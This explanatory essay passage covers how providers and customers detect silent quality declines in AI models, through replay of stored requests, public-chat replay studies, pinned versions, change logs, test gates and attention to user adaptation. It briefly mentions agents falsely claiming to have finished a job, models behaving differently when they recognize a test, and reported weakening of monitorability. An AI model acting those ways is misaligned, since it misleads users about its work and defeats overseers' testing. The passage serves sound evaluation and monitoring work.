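Replay, which OpenAI used to forecast misbehavior, holds the usage mix constant by giving the old and new versions identical requests. To look for a decline, a team saves a random sample of requests, along with the earlier conversation, files and settings that each depends on. The team then runs both versions on the sample and scores the answers with a test, or with a grader that is not told which version wrote which answer.

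The stored setting has to resemble the real one. Williams and colleagues measured how closely theirs did by replaying GPT-5.4's own recent conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the requests both matched live service, so any difference from the live rates came from the replay set-up. Without such differences, their largest forecasting error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. A team that uses replay to look for decline could run the same check first to learn how large a false decline its own set-up can produce.

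OpenAI's simulated coding-agent sessions were much more realistic when the model simulating the tools was given extra material, such as the original session and the code as it stood at the time. A judge that saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6 percent of the time without this material and 49.5 percent of the time with it, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

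Replay can still make a worse model look better than it is. Each stored conversation contains the old model's earlier answers, which give the new model a good start and leave it only the next reply to write. Replay may therefore miss a fault that builds up over twenty turns or appears only after an hour-long break. The stored requests also go out of date, as the sample of 90 men and 10 women did.

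Outsiders can replay public conversations to estimate how often a model misbehaves in private use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehavior with those in private ChatGPT traffic. The predictions were within a factor of about three on average, and 95 percent were within a factor of about 11. These errors are far too large for a single run to detect a small decline. Repeated runs could do better, because an error that is the same every month cancels out when the months are compared.

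This approach again works least well for agents. For the six kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to agentic work, such as claiming to have finished a job, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat comes from a time when people mostly used AI models to chat, and two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages. However, anyone can send the same public requests to several companies' models, as Sheahan and Carroll did with 10,000 prompts and 15 models from four companies.

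Real requests have another advantage over benchmarks, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. The UK AI Security Institute's pre-release testing indicates that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

### Pinned versions and change logs

Customers can avoid some silent updates by requesting a pinned version, a dated or numbered model name that the provider promises not to redirect to a newer model. If the success rate in everyday use then falls while results on replayed old requests stay level, the customer should check for changes in its own users and software before blaming the model.

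Pinning a model version usually fixes little besides the weights. The faults that Anthropic found in August and September 2025 were in routing, server settings and a compiler, so they could have affected customers with pinned models too. The suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found with probes were also mostly on open-weight models, whose names hadn't changed. Pinning also works only until the provider retires the version.

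A complete change log covers the other layers. It should record when each change was made, which layer it affected, and what share of traffic received it, including changes that engineers expect to make no difference. If an alarm goes off on Thursday, engineers can then start with a short list of Wednesday's changes. But a log records what people meant to do, and a harmful change can look routine, as Anthropic's load-balancing change of August 2025 did.

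Chishti and colleagues say that providers rarely expose version identifiers or detailed notes on updates, and they propose that customers run their own tests. A customer lists its product's requirements, groups test prompts by the kind of damage a failure would do, and blocks an update if the results for any group fall below that group's threshold. For a coding product, the customer might require that 95 percent of database functions pass their tests and that every structured reply be in the correct format. The customer records the model's name and the time of each run so it can later match a failure to a change.

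In a small trial with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, scoring groups of prompts separately was useful because an overall score could have hidden failures in some tasks behind good results in others. Results for database and login functions stayed fairly stable across versions, while results for tasks that required structured JSON output varied much more. One model wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python.

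Such a gate can block an update only if the customer can postpone it. When the provider changes a live service without notice, the same tests can at best raise an alarm afterwards. Strict thresholds also cause false alarms, as Chishti and colleagues acknowledge. If an unchanged model makes a formatting error in one of every 200 replies on average, a test that requires all 100 sampled replies to be correctly formatted will fail it 39 percent of the time.

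### When users learn to work around a model

These remedies mostly don't account for how people adapt to bad answers. Users write longer instructions, split a job into small steps, paste in the file that the agent failed to read, or keep the hard problems for themselves. Vanik's script that made Claude Code continue whenever it tried to stop was one such workaround.

Xie also points to this feedback but does not measure how much users of language models adapt. The best evidence remains the web search experiment by Song and colleagues, in which people given worse results shifted towards easier searches within weeks.

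Users' adaptation can make a decline look smaller than it is. If an update lowers success from 82 to 77 percent on requests as people used to write them, and more careful instructions recover 3 points, the logs will show 80 percent. A monitor of success rates would credit the model with the users' extra work. Reweighting might hide even more of the decline, because a detailed request can look like a harder task, and the remaining failures would then be put down to difficulty.

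If the provider keeps some users on the old version, it can measure how users adapt by comparing the length of the two groups' instructions and the number of messages they need to finish similar jobs. This does not fully correct for adaptation, since each group adapts to the version it has. For replay, the provider should use requests saved before the update, because later ones may already contain a line such as "read the whole file before you edit it", which would help a careless model pass.
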